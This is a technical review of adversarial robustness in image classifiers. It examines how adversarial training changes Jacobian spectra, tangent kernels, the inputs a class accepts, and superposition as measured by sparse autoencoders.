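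The researchers then trained new networks to rely on particular frequency bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of all waves outside the chosen band. This destroys the shapes those waves form but keeps their power, so the network has to use the chosen band to classify these images. Each condition had five training runs.

Networks biased toward the middle band became less robust than the baseline, despite the correlation of 0.98. Those biased toward low frequencies became at most slightly more robust, although their reliance on low frequencies had shifted much further than that of the brain-matched networks. Combining the two bands also reduced robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is mostly a by-product of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust.

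Adversarial training may differ, since it penalizes sensitivity directly. But the linear model is a reason for similar caution, because the penalty acts on the total length of w, and the loss of fine detail accounts for only part of the shortening.

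## Local sensitivity and the inputs a class accepts

In the linear model, the length of w determines how far an attack can move the prediction. For a hidden layer, the corresponding quantity is the size of the Jacobian, which describes the layer near a single image rather than across a set of images.

### The Jacobian near one image

The Jacobian J has a set of perpendicular directions in pixel space, each with a singular value σ. Moving the image a small distance ε along one of these directions moves the activations by εσ, so the layer is smooth near the image if all the singular values are small.

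The singular values also give an eigenspectrum. Suppose we make many copies of one image and add independent noise of variance s² to every pixel. If the noise is weak, the covariance matrix of the activations is approximately

$$s^2 J J^{\top},$$

and its eigenvalues are s²σ₁², s²σ₂² and so on. One can therefore compute a participation ratio or a stable rank for the neighbourhood of a single image.

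This local spectrum can differ greatly from the eigenspectrum computed over a dataset. For example, the always-black border pixel with a large weight adds nothing to the dataset's eigenspectrum but adds a large singular value to the Jacobian.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, measured all the singular values for the penultimate layer of a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, at 200 test images and at attacked versions of them. Adversarial training made the singular values much smaller. In both standard and adversarially trained networks, adversarial perturbations lay mostly along the directions with the largest singular values.

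Attacks find these directions because projected gradient descent resembles the power method, a standard way to compute a matrix's largest singular value. If the attack tries to move the network's output as far as possible, each round does roughly the following:

1. The forward pass multiplies the current perturbation by J, which gives the change in the output.
2. The backward pass multiplies that change by the transpose of J, which gives a new direction in pixel space.
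3. The projection rescales the result to fit the budget.

Each round multiplies the perturbation's component along a given singular direction by σ², the square of that direction's singular value. If the largest singular value is twice the next, one round raises the ratio between their two components fourfold, and five rounds raise it 1,024-fold. A one-step attack stops after the first round, when the perturbation is often still far from the worst direction. Roth and colleagues say this is why training against one-step attacks protects poorly against attacks with more steps.

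They also proved that, under three conditions, adversarial training with an L2 budget is equivalent to penalizing the largest singular value of the output's Jacobian. The attack must maximize the L2 distance between the outputs for the clean and perturbed images, which is closer to the second term of TRADES than to the original adversarial training objective. The attack must also use a very large step size. Finally, every perturbation within the budget must stay inside a region where no unit switches on or off, so that the network is exactly linear there.

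Practical training doesn't meet these conditions exactly, but adversarially trained networks come close to meeting the last one. Their activations stayed near the linear prediction for perturbations up to about the size used in training, even in the direction of an attack. The standard network's activations departed from it much more. The largest singular value of its Jacobian also grew as the perturbed image moved away from the clean one, so the Jacobian at the clean image understates how far an attack can move the network's activations.

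These changes occurred only near real images. Adversarial training enlarged the linear regions around test images but not around random points in pixel space. This is one reason a layer's weights are a poor guide to its sensitivity. Multiplying the largest singular values of all the weight matrices gives an upper bound on the Jacobian's largest singular value, but this bound applies everywhere in pixel space and can be far too high near real images.

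The reported singular values are not normalized by the spread of the activations, so some of the reduction could come from smaller activations overall. Smaller activations are probably not the main cause, because networks trained with a direct penalty on the largest singular value instead of adversarial training were about equally robust.

It is less clear whether adversarial training also changes the shape of the local spectrum. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) computed the Jacobian's singular values for a small fully connected network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, averaged over the test set. Training on one-step adversarial examples reduced all the singular values and made them decay much faster than in the baseline network. The spectrum therefore became more concentrated as well as smaller, but experiments on larger networks suggest that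 the greater concentration is not general.

### Small edits and random noise

A full Jacobian is expensive to compute for a large network, but measuring a layer's response to a few chosen perturbations is cheap. Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, used small edits that keep a photograph realistic, such as raising the brightness by 2%, rotating the image by two degrees or blurring it slightly. Their method has three steps:

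1. Apply 19 edits to an image, one at a time, and record how each changes the activations of a layer.
2. Scale each change to approximate a derivative, and collect the 19 results as the columns of a matrix.
3. Compute the stable rank of the matrix (the sum of its squared singular values over the largest of them).

The stable rank is 1 if all the edits move the activations along the same line, and 19 if they move the activations equally far in 19 perpendicular directions. Kvinge and colleagues repeated the procedure with random Gaussian noise in place of the edits.

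In a standard ResNet-50, the stable rank for noise was high at the input and dropped quickly in the first layers, while the stable rank for edits stayed fairly steady until the final classification layer. This difference might have arisen because the noise vectors, unlike the edits, are nearly perpendicular to one another. To check, the researchers randomly rotated the whole set of edits in pixel space, which keeps the angles between them but makes them meaningless as edits. The stable rank for the rotated edits then dropped as it had for noise.

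They next compared ResNet-50s trained with several L2 budgets, averaging across 40 ImageNet images. As the budget rose, the stable rank for edits generally fell slightly, mostly in the early layers, while the stable rank for noise generally rose.

Kvinge and colleagues describe this as adversarial training preserving noise at the expense of meaningful edits. Stable rank measures how evenly the response is spread, not how large it is, so a robust network can have a higher stable rank for noise and still respond to it more weakly. Suppose the 19 responses to noise in a standard network have one singular value of 10 and eighteen of 1. The stable rank is 118/100, or about 1.2. If all 19 singular values in a robust network are 0.5, the stable rank is 19, although the response is weaker in every direction.

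Adversarial training could easily cause such a change. According to Roth and colleagues' theorem, the training acts mainly on the largest singular value, which sets the denominator of the stable rank. If that value falls by more than the others, the stable rank rises while the layer becomes less sensitive.

The stable rank for noise also indicates the shape of the Jacobian's whole spectrum. Suppose a layer responds equally to P perpendicular directions in pixel space and not at all to the others. Its responses to 19 random noise vectors then have a stable rank of about 4 when P is 10, about 10 when P is 100, and about 15 when P is 1,000. The rise in stable rank that Kvinge and colleagues found therefore suggests that the robust ResNet-50s have a more even local spectrum, the opposite of the faster decay in the small fully connected network. The two studies differ in architecture, images and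 attack, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the opposite results. The natural next step is to measure the full set of singular values in a pair of ResNets.

Neither the edits nor the noise is close to a worst-case perturbation. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 pixel values, so the span of 19 random directions contains, on average, about 0.013% of the squared length of any given perturbation and could miss an adversarial direction almost entirely. The absolute values of the stable rank also depend on the choice of perturbations. Adding more edits raised it, but adding more noise vectors hardly changed it at layers after the input.

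The slight fall for edits agrees in direction with the faster spectral decay that Kong and colleagues found, because edits resemble the differences between real photographs. So a robust network's activations can be more concentrated than a standard network's when the image changes realistically, and less concentrated when it changes at random.

Lower clean accuracy might explain part of both trends. Across a range of networks, Kvinge and colleagues found that those with a higher stable rank for edits were generally more accurate. Robust networks are less accurate than standard ones. They also found that over most of a ResNet-18's standard training, the stable rank for edits rose while the stable rank for noise fell. Robust ResNet-50s thus differ from standard ones in the same way that a partly trained network differs from a fully trained one. Comparing robust networks with standard networks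 of equal clean accuracy would help show how much of the two trends lower accuracy explains.

### Gradients with respect to the weights

Several studies of adversarial training report the spectrum of the tangent kernel, which uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels. For two images x and x′ and an output f, it is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_{\theta} f(x)\cdot\nabla_{\theta} f(x').$$

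The kernel for two images is large if changing the weights to raise the output for one would also raise it for the other. Computing it for every pair among N images gives an N by N matrix, whose eigenvalues show how many groups of images the network can adjust independently. With several classes, researchers usually average the matrices for each class score.

The tangent kernel is partly linked to the eigenspectrum of activations. The derivative of a class score with respect to that class's weights in the final classifier is the vector of penultimate-layer activations. The kernel is therefore the similarity of two images' activations in that layer plus a contribution from every earlier layer. A change in any of these layers can change the kernel's effective rank.

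*Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) tracked the kernel of ResNet-18s on 500 training images over 100 epochs. With both standard and adversarial training, the kernel changed rapidly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two kinds of training led to different kernels.

The kernel from adversarial training retains much of the network's robustness. Loo and colleagues froze this kernel, discarded the network's predictions and trained a new linear model on the frozen gradients, using only clean images. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the new model had a robust accuracy of 55.5%, compared with 51.8% for the adversarially trained network itself. A network from standard training had no robust accuracy, but a linear model trained in the same way on its kernel reached 41.4%.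 Standard training therefore also produces gradients that could support a fairly robust classifier.

Effective rank does not capture this difference reliably. Loo and colleagues had found a higher effective rank in robust networks, as Li, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*. Li's group trained ResNet-18s for twice as long, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Their adversarially trained networks also had a higher effective rank until the first cut. The kernels then changed sharply again, and the difference in effective rank between multi-step adversarial training and standard training disappeared.

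Results from the other training methods in the study make effective rank look even less informative. A network trained against one-step attacks had lost its robustness, yet its effective rank was similar to that of the standard network and the network trained against multi-step attacks. A variant of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting produced a robust network with a lower effective rank than the other three. Li and colleagues conclude that effective rank does not reflect robustness. Their result also shows how much a spectral comparison can depend on when training stops.

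Results in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) seem to contradict the finding of higher effective rank early in training. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the 20 largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel made up a much larger share of the sum of squared eigenvalues with adversarial training than with standard training, so the kernel was more concentrated. It was also orders of magnitude smaller overall.

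Both findings could be true of the same kernels. Suppose that for a batch of 256 images, the standard network's kernel has 100 equal eigenvalues and 156 zeros. The top 20 account for 20% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, and the effective rank is 100. If the robust network's kernel has 20 eigenvalues of 5 and 236 of 1, the top 20 account for 68%, but the effective rank is 208.

Tsilivis and Kempe also tested whether concentration itself could make a classifier robust. For very wide networks, whose kernels stay fixed during training, they split the kernel's prediction into one part per eigenvector and attacked each part separately. The parts with the largest eigenvalues tended to be the most robust, but keeping only the robust parts did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

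Theory does not fix the direction of the change either. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, studied how the kernel's spectrum changes when small perturbations are added to the inputs. They use the term "effective rank" for what is here called the participation ratio. If a perturbation of size ρ changes the kernel matrix from K to K + ρE, the participation ratio changes by approximately

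$$2\,\mathrm{PR}(K)\left[\frac{\operatorname{tr}E}{\operatorname{tr}K}-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KE)}{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)}\right]\rho .$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The bracket is positive if the perturbation adds relatively more to the weak directions than to the strong ones. For example, a kernel with eigenvalues 3 and 1 has a participation ratio of 1.6. Adding 0.1 to the smaller eigenvalue raises the ratio to about 1.65, and adding 0.1 to the larger one lowers it to about 1.58. The derivation doesn't guarantee that adversarial perturbations add relatively more to the weak directions. It also describes the perturbed inputs of a given network before any training on them.

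### The inputs a class accepts

Salvatore and colleagues study how much of pixel space a network assigns to a class. They consider the set of all inputs, recognizable or not, that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set for CIFAR-10, they start from an image of random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the network's confidence in the class until it passes 90%. The covariance matrix of the pixel values across many such samples has a participation ratio of at most 3,072.

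| Inputs | Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio in pixel space |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | – | about 10 |
| Accepted by a standard network | 0% | about 3,060 |
| Accepted by a moderately robust network | 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
| Accepted by a highly robust network | 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog) and 140 (horse), its three classes with recognizable samples |

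Across 18 networks, the average participation ratio over classes fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. Samples from most networks looked like noise, but in highly robust networks, samples for a few classes with low participation ratios showed recognizable animals.

The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, where the participation ratio was over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images of one class. That comparison included only networks with a clean accuracy of at least 70%, which reduces the influence of differences in accuracy. The set was also very large for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The participation ratio was over 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and was no different for a string of random letters.

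Salvatore and colleagues propose that such large sets explain adversarial examples. If the inputs accepted as "cat" fill almost all of pixel space, any photograph of a dog must be close to one of them. To make this precise, they model the set as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions in a pixel space of D dimensions, centred at a random point. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

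$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6. In each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, nothing makes up for this difference, so each adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

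For CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions. It falls to about 50 if the ellipsoid has all 3,072 and its radii are spread evenly between 6 and 30. (The formula gives about 11 in this case, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.)

The argument depends on the set's size as much as on its dimension. If R is close to zero, the formula gives D/6, or 512, for every value of d, so a tiny ball with all 3,072 dimensions is as far away as a single point. Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7.1, whereas the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of at most 1.74, so an attacker could not reach the full-dimensional ellipsoid from a typical random image. The model explains why larger sets are closer, but not why real networks are so fragile.

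Strictly speaking, the set has the same dimension for every network. If a network assigns an input more than 90% confidence, it does the same for all sufficiently close inputs, because its output changes continuously. The set therefore extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions, even for the most robust network. The participation ratio falls because the samples vary much more in some directions than in others.

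To test the prediction about distance, Salvatore and colleagues measured how far each search had moved from its starting noise. The squared distance was about 600 for the sets with the lowest participation ratios and close to zero for those with the highest. Searches that started from natural images covered slightly shorter distances, which were strongly correlated across networks with the distances from noise.

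However, the distance and the participation ratio come from the same searches, so they are not independent evidence. If a search ends almost where it began, its samples are still nearly uniform noise, which has a participation ratio of 3,072 by construction. The standard networks' eigenvalues fit this explanation, since they cluster around 0.1, close to the uniform noise variance of 1/12. The figure of 3,060 may therefore show little more than that a standard network will accept almost any noise image as any class after a tiny change, which is striking but concerns distance more than dimension.

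The confidence threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, whereas robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident even on images they classify correctly. A 90% threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's set, and the search has to go further to reach the threshold. This could account for some of the fall in participation ratio. Setting each network's threshold at its own typical confidence would show how much.

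The participation ratio can also fall while the noise remains. Suppose a search keeps the noise and adds variation along 20 coarse patterns, with the total added variance equal to that of the noise. The participation ratio drops from 3,072 to about 78, although 3,052 directions vary as much as before. For robust networks, the measured spectra also broaden towards small eigenvalues, which suggests that the search does more than add variation to the noise. Robust networks' samples also have relatively more power at low spatial frequencies, which is consistent with these networks' greater reliance on coarse information. But the samples' main directions of variation matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

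All these participation ratios describe pixels, so they can't be compared with one computed from a hidden layer. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose a classifier's first layer is linear and depends on only 12 directions in pixel space. The layer's activations then vary in at most 12 dimensions, but the inputs the classifier accepts for a class can vary freely in the other 3,060, within the limits on pixel values. If the layer depended on more directions, its activations could have more dimensions, and the classifier could reject more of the noise images that a standard network accepts. A smaller set of accepted inputs is therefore not evidence that a robust network's hidden representations are lower-dimensional.

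## Number of features and superposition

Participation ratio and effective rank measure how many perpendicular directions a layer's activations vary along, which can't exceed the layer's number of units. But a layer can represent more features than it has units, where a feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that the layer represents by activity along one direction. Some of these directions must then overlap, which researchers call superposition. Several researchers have proposed that attackers exploit this overlap. If so, adversarial training might reduce the number of features a network represents without necessarily making its activations lower-dimensional.

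### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a very small network. Its input x is a list of feature values, many of them zero on any given input. The network squeezes the list into a few hidden units h and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

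With five features and two hidden units, the number of features the network represented depended on how often they were zero. When they were rarely zero, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

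The pentagon works because errors are small when few features are active. Suppose all directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with value 1. Projecting onto the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and an offset of −0.31 removes the false signals at the neighbours, though it also lowers the true value to 0.69. Two active features can interfere more, but if each of the five is independently active on 10% of inputs, two or more are active on only about 8%.

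### How an attacker could use the overlap

An attacker can choose combinations that hardly ever occur in the data. Raising every feature that overlaps positively with a target, and lowering every one that overlaps negatively, moves the target's readout by the sum of many small effects. If k features have directions of length 1 spread evenly over n dimensions, a perturbation of x with L2 length ε can move any one readout, before the ReLU, by at most

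$$\varepsilon\sqrt{k/n}.$$

This is ε when every feature has its own dimension, 1.58ε for the pentagon and 2.24ε for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They measured this number by summing the squared entries of the weight matrix W and dividing by the number of hidden units. The sum approximates the number of represented features because the direction of each has length close to 1.

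In these experiments the attacker changes the features directly, whereas an attacker on an image classifier changes pixels. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting closer to classification. Its artificial inputs contain separate evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this evidence through a narrow layer. In such a network, the overlaps between class directions determine the perturbation that most favours a wrong class. Projected gradient descent found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer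 without also changing the correct answer.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the classifier of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. With two units in that layer, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with how an attack moved the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16. Strong weight decay without a narrow layer also raised the correlation. Yet robustness under attack was low at every width, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. So the overlap influenced which perturbations worked, but removing most of it did not make the networks robust. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

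### Adversarial training in toy models

If superposition, the overlap between features, makes a network vulnerable to attacks, adversarial training should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly and found that it did, but eliminating superposition required perturbations 80% as long as the input.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied the effect in more detail in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units, varying the share of nonzero features from 100% down to 10%. They then trained adversarial counterparts with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs. The attack was a single gradient step with a length of 10% of the input's.

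At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks represented fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network. Other factors also affected robustness. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their features per dimension would suggest, and vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. It may occur because each feature then overlaps with only one other, and an active feature pushes its partner's readout well below zero, where small changes don't affect the ReLU's output.

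Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested which features adversarial training removes. The experiment used the same 100 features and 20 hidden units, but multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 low-amplitude features at all four sparsity levels tested. The standard network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels, where features were zero 88% and 90% of the time.

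The result is clear partly because the two groups of features differ so much in amplitude. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.3 for these inputs. A low-amplitude feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can change it by several times its largest value. The linear regression model of adversarial training also removes directions whose variation is small compared with the budget, such as fine detail in images, and it involves no superposition. The network might therefore drop the same 70 features even with 100 hidden units, enough to represent every feature. In that case, less superposition would be a by-product of robustness. Repeating the experiment with 100 hidden units would test this.

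Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels because adversarial training consistently dropped more features in that range. When all features had the same amplitude, both kinds of network dropped most of them at sparsities of 70% and below and kept all of them at 98% and above. So even in this toy model, adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features.

### Estimating features in trained networks

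Nobody knows the true features of a trained image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The set usually has several times as many directions as the layer has units. For each image, the autoencoder gives every direction a coefficient, called a latent, and training keeps most latents at zero.

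Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s that had been trained with L2 perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. When the autoencoders could use only 8, 16 or 32 latents per input, they reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition in those networks and say they have no alternative hypothesis.

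Faster spectral decay is one possible explanation for the improvement in reconstruction. For the 1,000-eigenvalue spectra in the earlier worked example, the 32 directions with the most variance account for 16% of the total when α is 0.5 and 54% when α is 1. A sparse autoencoder can use different directions for different inputs, but it should also reconstruct activations more easily when their variance is concentrated. Kong and colleagues found slightly faster decay in a robust ResNet-18, so some of the improvement could occur without any change in the number of features. Gorton and Lewis scaled each network's activations to a standard size, which removes differences in overall scale but not in the concentration of variance.

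A multi-step attack also raised the number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351 per image. This would be expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But a one-step attack raised the number only to 128, and an autoencoder may also use more latents because attacked images differ from those it learned to reconstruct.

### A count based on entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the autoencoder's output into a count of features. Their method has four steps:

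1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations for 10,000 test samples, with four times as many latents as the layer has units.
2. Add up the absolute value of each latent over all samples.
3. Divide each sum by the total, which gives every latent a share of the activity.
4. Compute the exponential of the entropy of the shares, as for effective rank but with latents in place of eigenvalues.

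Four latents with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 count as about 3.4 features, because weak or rare features count for less. The measure of superposition is this count divided by the number of units, so five equal features in two units score 2.5. A score above 1 means that features must share dimensions.

In a convolutional layer, the units are channels, and each position in the image is a separate sample. The same edge detected in two places therefore counts as one feature. To check the method, Bereska and colleagues applied it to 100 toy networks with 20 features in five units. The scores correlated at 0.94 with scores computed directly from the networks' weights.

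### Why the count can rise or fall

Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained fully connected and convolutional networks using projected gradient descent attacks. They varied the number of classes, the network width and the dataset (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10). Adversarial training increased the feature count by up to 100% with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% with ten.

Each set of networks is summarized by a normalized slope, which is the slope of a line fitted to the feature count against the training budget, divided by the count after standard training. A normalized slope of −1, for example, means that a budget of 0.3 removes 30% of the features. The table shows how the normalized slope changed with the task and the network.

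| Comparison | Change in the slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task, for each step from 2 to 3, 5 and 10 classes | −0.745 ± 0.122 | below 0.001 |
| Wider single-layer network on MNIST, per unit of log width | +0.220 ± 0.037 | below 0.001 |
| Wider ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, per unit of log width | +31.0 ± 2.0 | 0.004 |

Single-layer networks with eight units or filters lost features regardless of the number of classes. Those with 512 units or 64 filters gained features even with ten classes. Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST, gave more negative slopes (p = 0.047).

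In ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced the number of features by up to 50% in the early layers, left it about the same in the middle layers and increased it up to fourfold in the late layers. When the network was a quarter of its usual width, the number fell less in the early layers and did not grow in the late ones.

Bereska and colleagues propose that whether adversarial training increases or decreases the number of features depends on the demands of the task relative to the network's capacity. In their account, a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it keeps only some of its features. This could reconcile the growing feature counts they found with Gorton and Lewis's results, since ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10 for a network of the same size. But the two groups used different proxies, and Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved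 how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of deep networks in general.

The proposal fits the broad trends better than the details. In three-class tasks, a budget of 0.1 often raised the feature count, while a budget of 0.3 lowered it below its starting value. A straight line fits such a curve poorly, and its slope can be near zero because the rise and fall cancel. Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, contrary to the trend. The largest drops in feature count occurred in the first layer of fully connected networks but in the second layer of convolutional ones. The difference between the counts for clean and attacked images was sometimes negligible and sometimes large. Bereska and colleagues report all these patterns but have no explanation for them.

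The ResNet-18 trend is also based on only four widths, and it is unclear which attack budgets were used. The paper lists budgets of up to 0.3, but its CIFAR-10 attack takes ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel value by at most 0.08 from its starting point. The slopes for ResNet-18 and the MNIST networks may therefore cover very different ranges of attack strength.

### How the autoencoder affects the count

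The count is based on an autoencoder's latents, which may not match the features the network uses. An autoencoder can split one feature into several latents, which raises the count, or miss features, which lowers it. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer from different starting weights may also give different counts. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only when the autoencoder settings are identical, and treat the count as a proxy for complexity rather than a literal number of features.

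Identical settings may still not make the comparison fair. The autoencoder minimizes

$$\|h-h'\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|,$$

where h′ is its reconstruction of the activations h and the zᵢ are the latents. If the activations become ten times as large, so do the latents that reconstruct them. The squared error grows a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold, so the penalty has a tenth of its former influence.

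The feature count depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. In a test on a simple artificial task, the count levelled off as the autoencoder grew when λ was 0.1 or more, but kept rising when λ was 0.01. The adversarial training experiments used λ = 0.1 throughout, and their listed settings do not include rescaling the activations. If adversarial training enlarged the activations in late layers and shrank them in early ones, this change in scale alone could make the feature counts rise in the late layers and fall in the early ones. Scaling every layer's activations to the same variance before training its autoencoder, as Gorton and Lewis did, would remove this problem.

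### Feature count and covariance rank

An eigenspectrum cannot show how many features are in superposition. In a layer with n units, the covariance matrix has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, however many features the layer represents. Bereska and colleagues encountered this limit when they tried to use eigenvalues to detect latents that always occur together. The covariance matrix of the latents also has at most n nonzero eigenvalues if the latents are a linear function of the activations.

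The toy model makes the difference explicit. If the features vary independently with the same variance v, the covariance matrix of the hidden units is

$$C = v\,WW^{\top}.$$

In the toy models, the measured number of features per dimension equals the average eigenvalue of WWᵀ. The decay exponent and the counts of directions do not reflect this number, because they do not depend on the overall scale of the eigenvalues. In a real network, the scale does not indicate the number of features either, because the network can change it without representing more features.

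The table compares several arrangements of features in 20 dimensions, all with directions of length 1 and equal variances. The last column gives the most that a perturbation of length ε can change any one readout.

| Arrangement | Features per dimension | Covariance rank | Participation ratio | Largest change in a readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 features, spread evenly | 5 | 20 | 20 | 2.24ε |
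| 30 features, spread evenly | 1.5 | 20 | 20 | 1.22ε |
| 30 features, 10 alone and 20 in opposite pairs | 1.5 | 20 | 18 | 1.41ε |
| 30 features, all in opposite pairs | 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 1.41ε |

From the first row to the second, the layer loses 70 features and an attacker's leverage falls by almost half, but the eigenspectrum keeps exactly the same shape because all 20 eigenvalues shrink by the same factor. Each feature's share of a dimension rises from 0.2 to 0.67, and the shares add up to 20 in both rows. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that the sum of such shares can never exceed the rank of W. The rank does not limit how many features share the dimensions.

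The 30 features that survive adversarial training in Elimadi's model can still fill all 20 dimensions of the hidden layer. But they tend to point in opposite directions, and 15 opposite pairs would leave five dimensions empty. Even then, the participation ratio might hardly change. Variance grows with the square of amplitude, so the 70 dropped features carried only about 0.26% of the input variance. If all the feature directions in the standard network had similar lengths, those features contributed a similarly small share of its hidden-layer variance.

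The eigenspectrum can also change while the number of features stays the same. Two perpendicular features with variance 1 give eigenvalues of 1 and 1. If the angle between them narrows to 60 degrees, the eigenvalues become 1.5 and 0.5, and the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. The rank doesn't determine which attacks work either. Stevinson and colleagues point out that two classifiers of the same rank can have entirely different overlaps between their class directions, which makes them vulnerable to different perturbations.

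### What the counts suggest about early and late layers

Bereska and colleagues do not report eigenspectra for their ResNet-18s. Inferring the spectra from the feature counts requires an assumption about where the lost and added features lie.

If the features lost in the early layers are weak, as in Elimadi's model, and lie mostly along low-variance directions, losing them would lower the tail of the spectrum across channels. Adversarially trained networks should then have a larger decay exponent and a somewhat lower effective rank than standard ones. This prediction agrees with the slightly faster decay that Kong and colleagues found in shallow and middle layers, although their spectra included spatial position and their networks were trained on ImageNet.

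In the late layers, the prediction is the reverse. If the added features use directions that had little variance before, the spectrum should decay more slowly and the effective rank should rise. If they instead share directions already in use, the number of features could grow fourfold with no change in the spectrum. Kong and colleagues saw no such reversal on ImageNet, so finding one on CIFAR-10 would suggest that the effect of adversarial training on late layers depends on the task.

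Neural collapse may also explain the growth. An autoencoder for a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 layer needs at most ten latents, one per class. But Bereska and colleagues trained their autoencoders on test images, which Su and colleagues found to be further from collapse after robust training. More variation within classes would require more latents, and the increase would be large as a ratio if the standard network's count was small. The added latents would then reflect weaker collapse, not features that protect against attacks.

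Measuring the channel covariance on the same activations given to the autoencoders would test the predictions for early and late layers. Splitting that covariance into between-class and within-class variation would show whether weaker collapse explains the growth in the late layers.

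## Imposing a decay rate without adversarial training

Adversarial training changes both a network's spectra and its robustness, so comparing trained networks can't show whether one causes the other. Three explanations fit such comparisons. Adversarial training may make the network robust by changing its spectrum. It may make the layers smoother, and smoothness may both change the spectrum and make the network robust. Or it may change the spectrum and the robustness through separate mechanisms. These explanations predict different results for experiments without adversarial training.

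| Causal picture | Changing only the spectrum | Making the layers smoother |
|---|---|---|
| Training changes the spectrum, which gives robustness | Robustness changes | Robustness changes only if the spectrum does |
| Training gives smoothness, which produces both | Robustness stays the same | Robustness rises, and the spectrum shifts as it does in adversarial training |
| Training produces both separately | Robustness stays the same | Robustness may rise, but the spectrum need not shift |

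Spectral regularization adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes a layer's eigenvalues toward a chosen decay. Researchers use it to test whether requiring a network to reach a certain spectrum during training makes the resulting network more robust. The claim is limited to training because a spectrum can change without affecting robustness. For example, stretching a layer's activations and shrinking the next layer's weights to match changes the spectrum but leaves every output the same.

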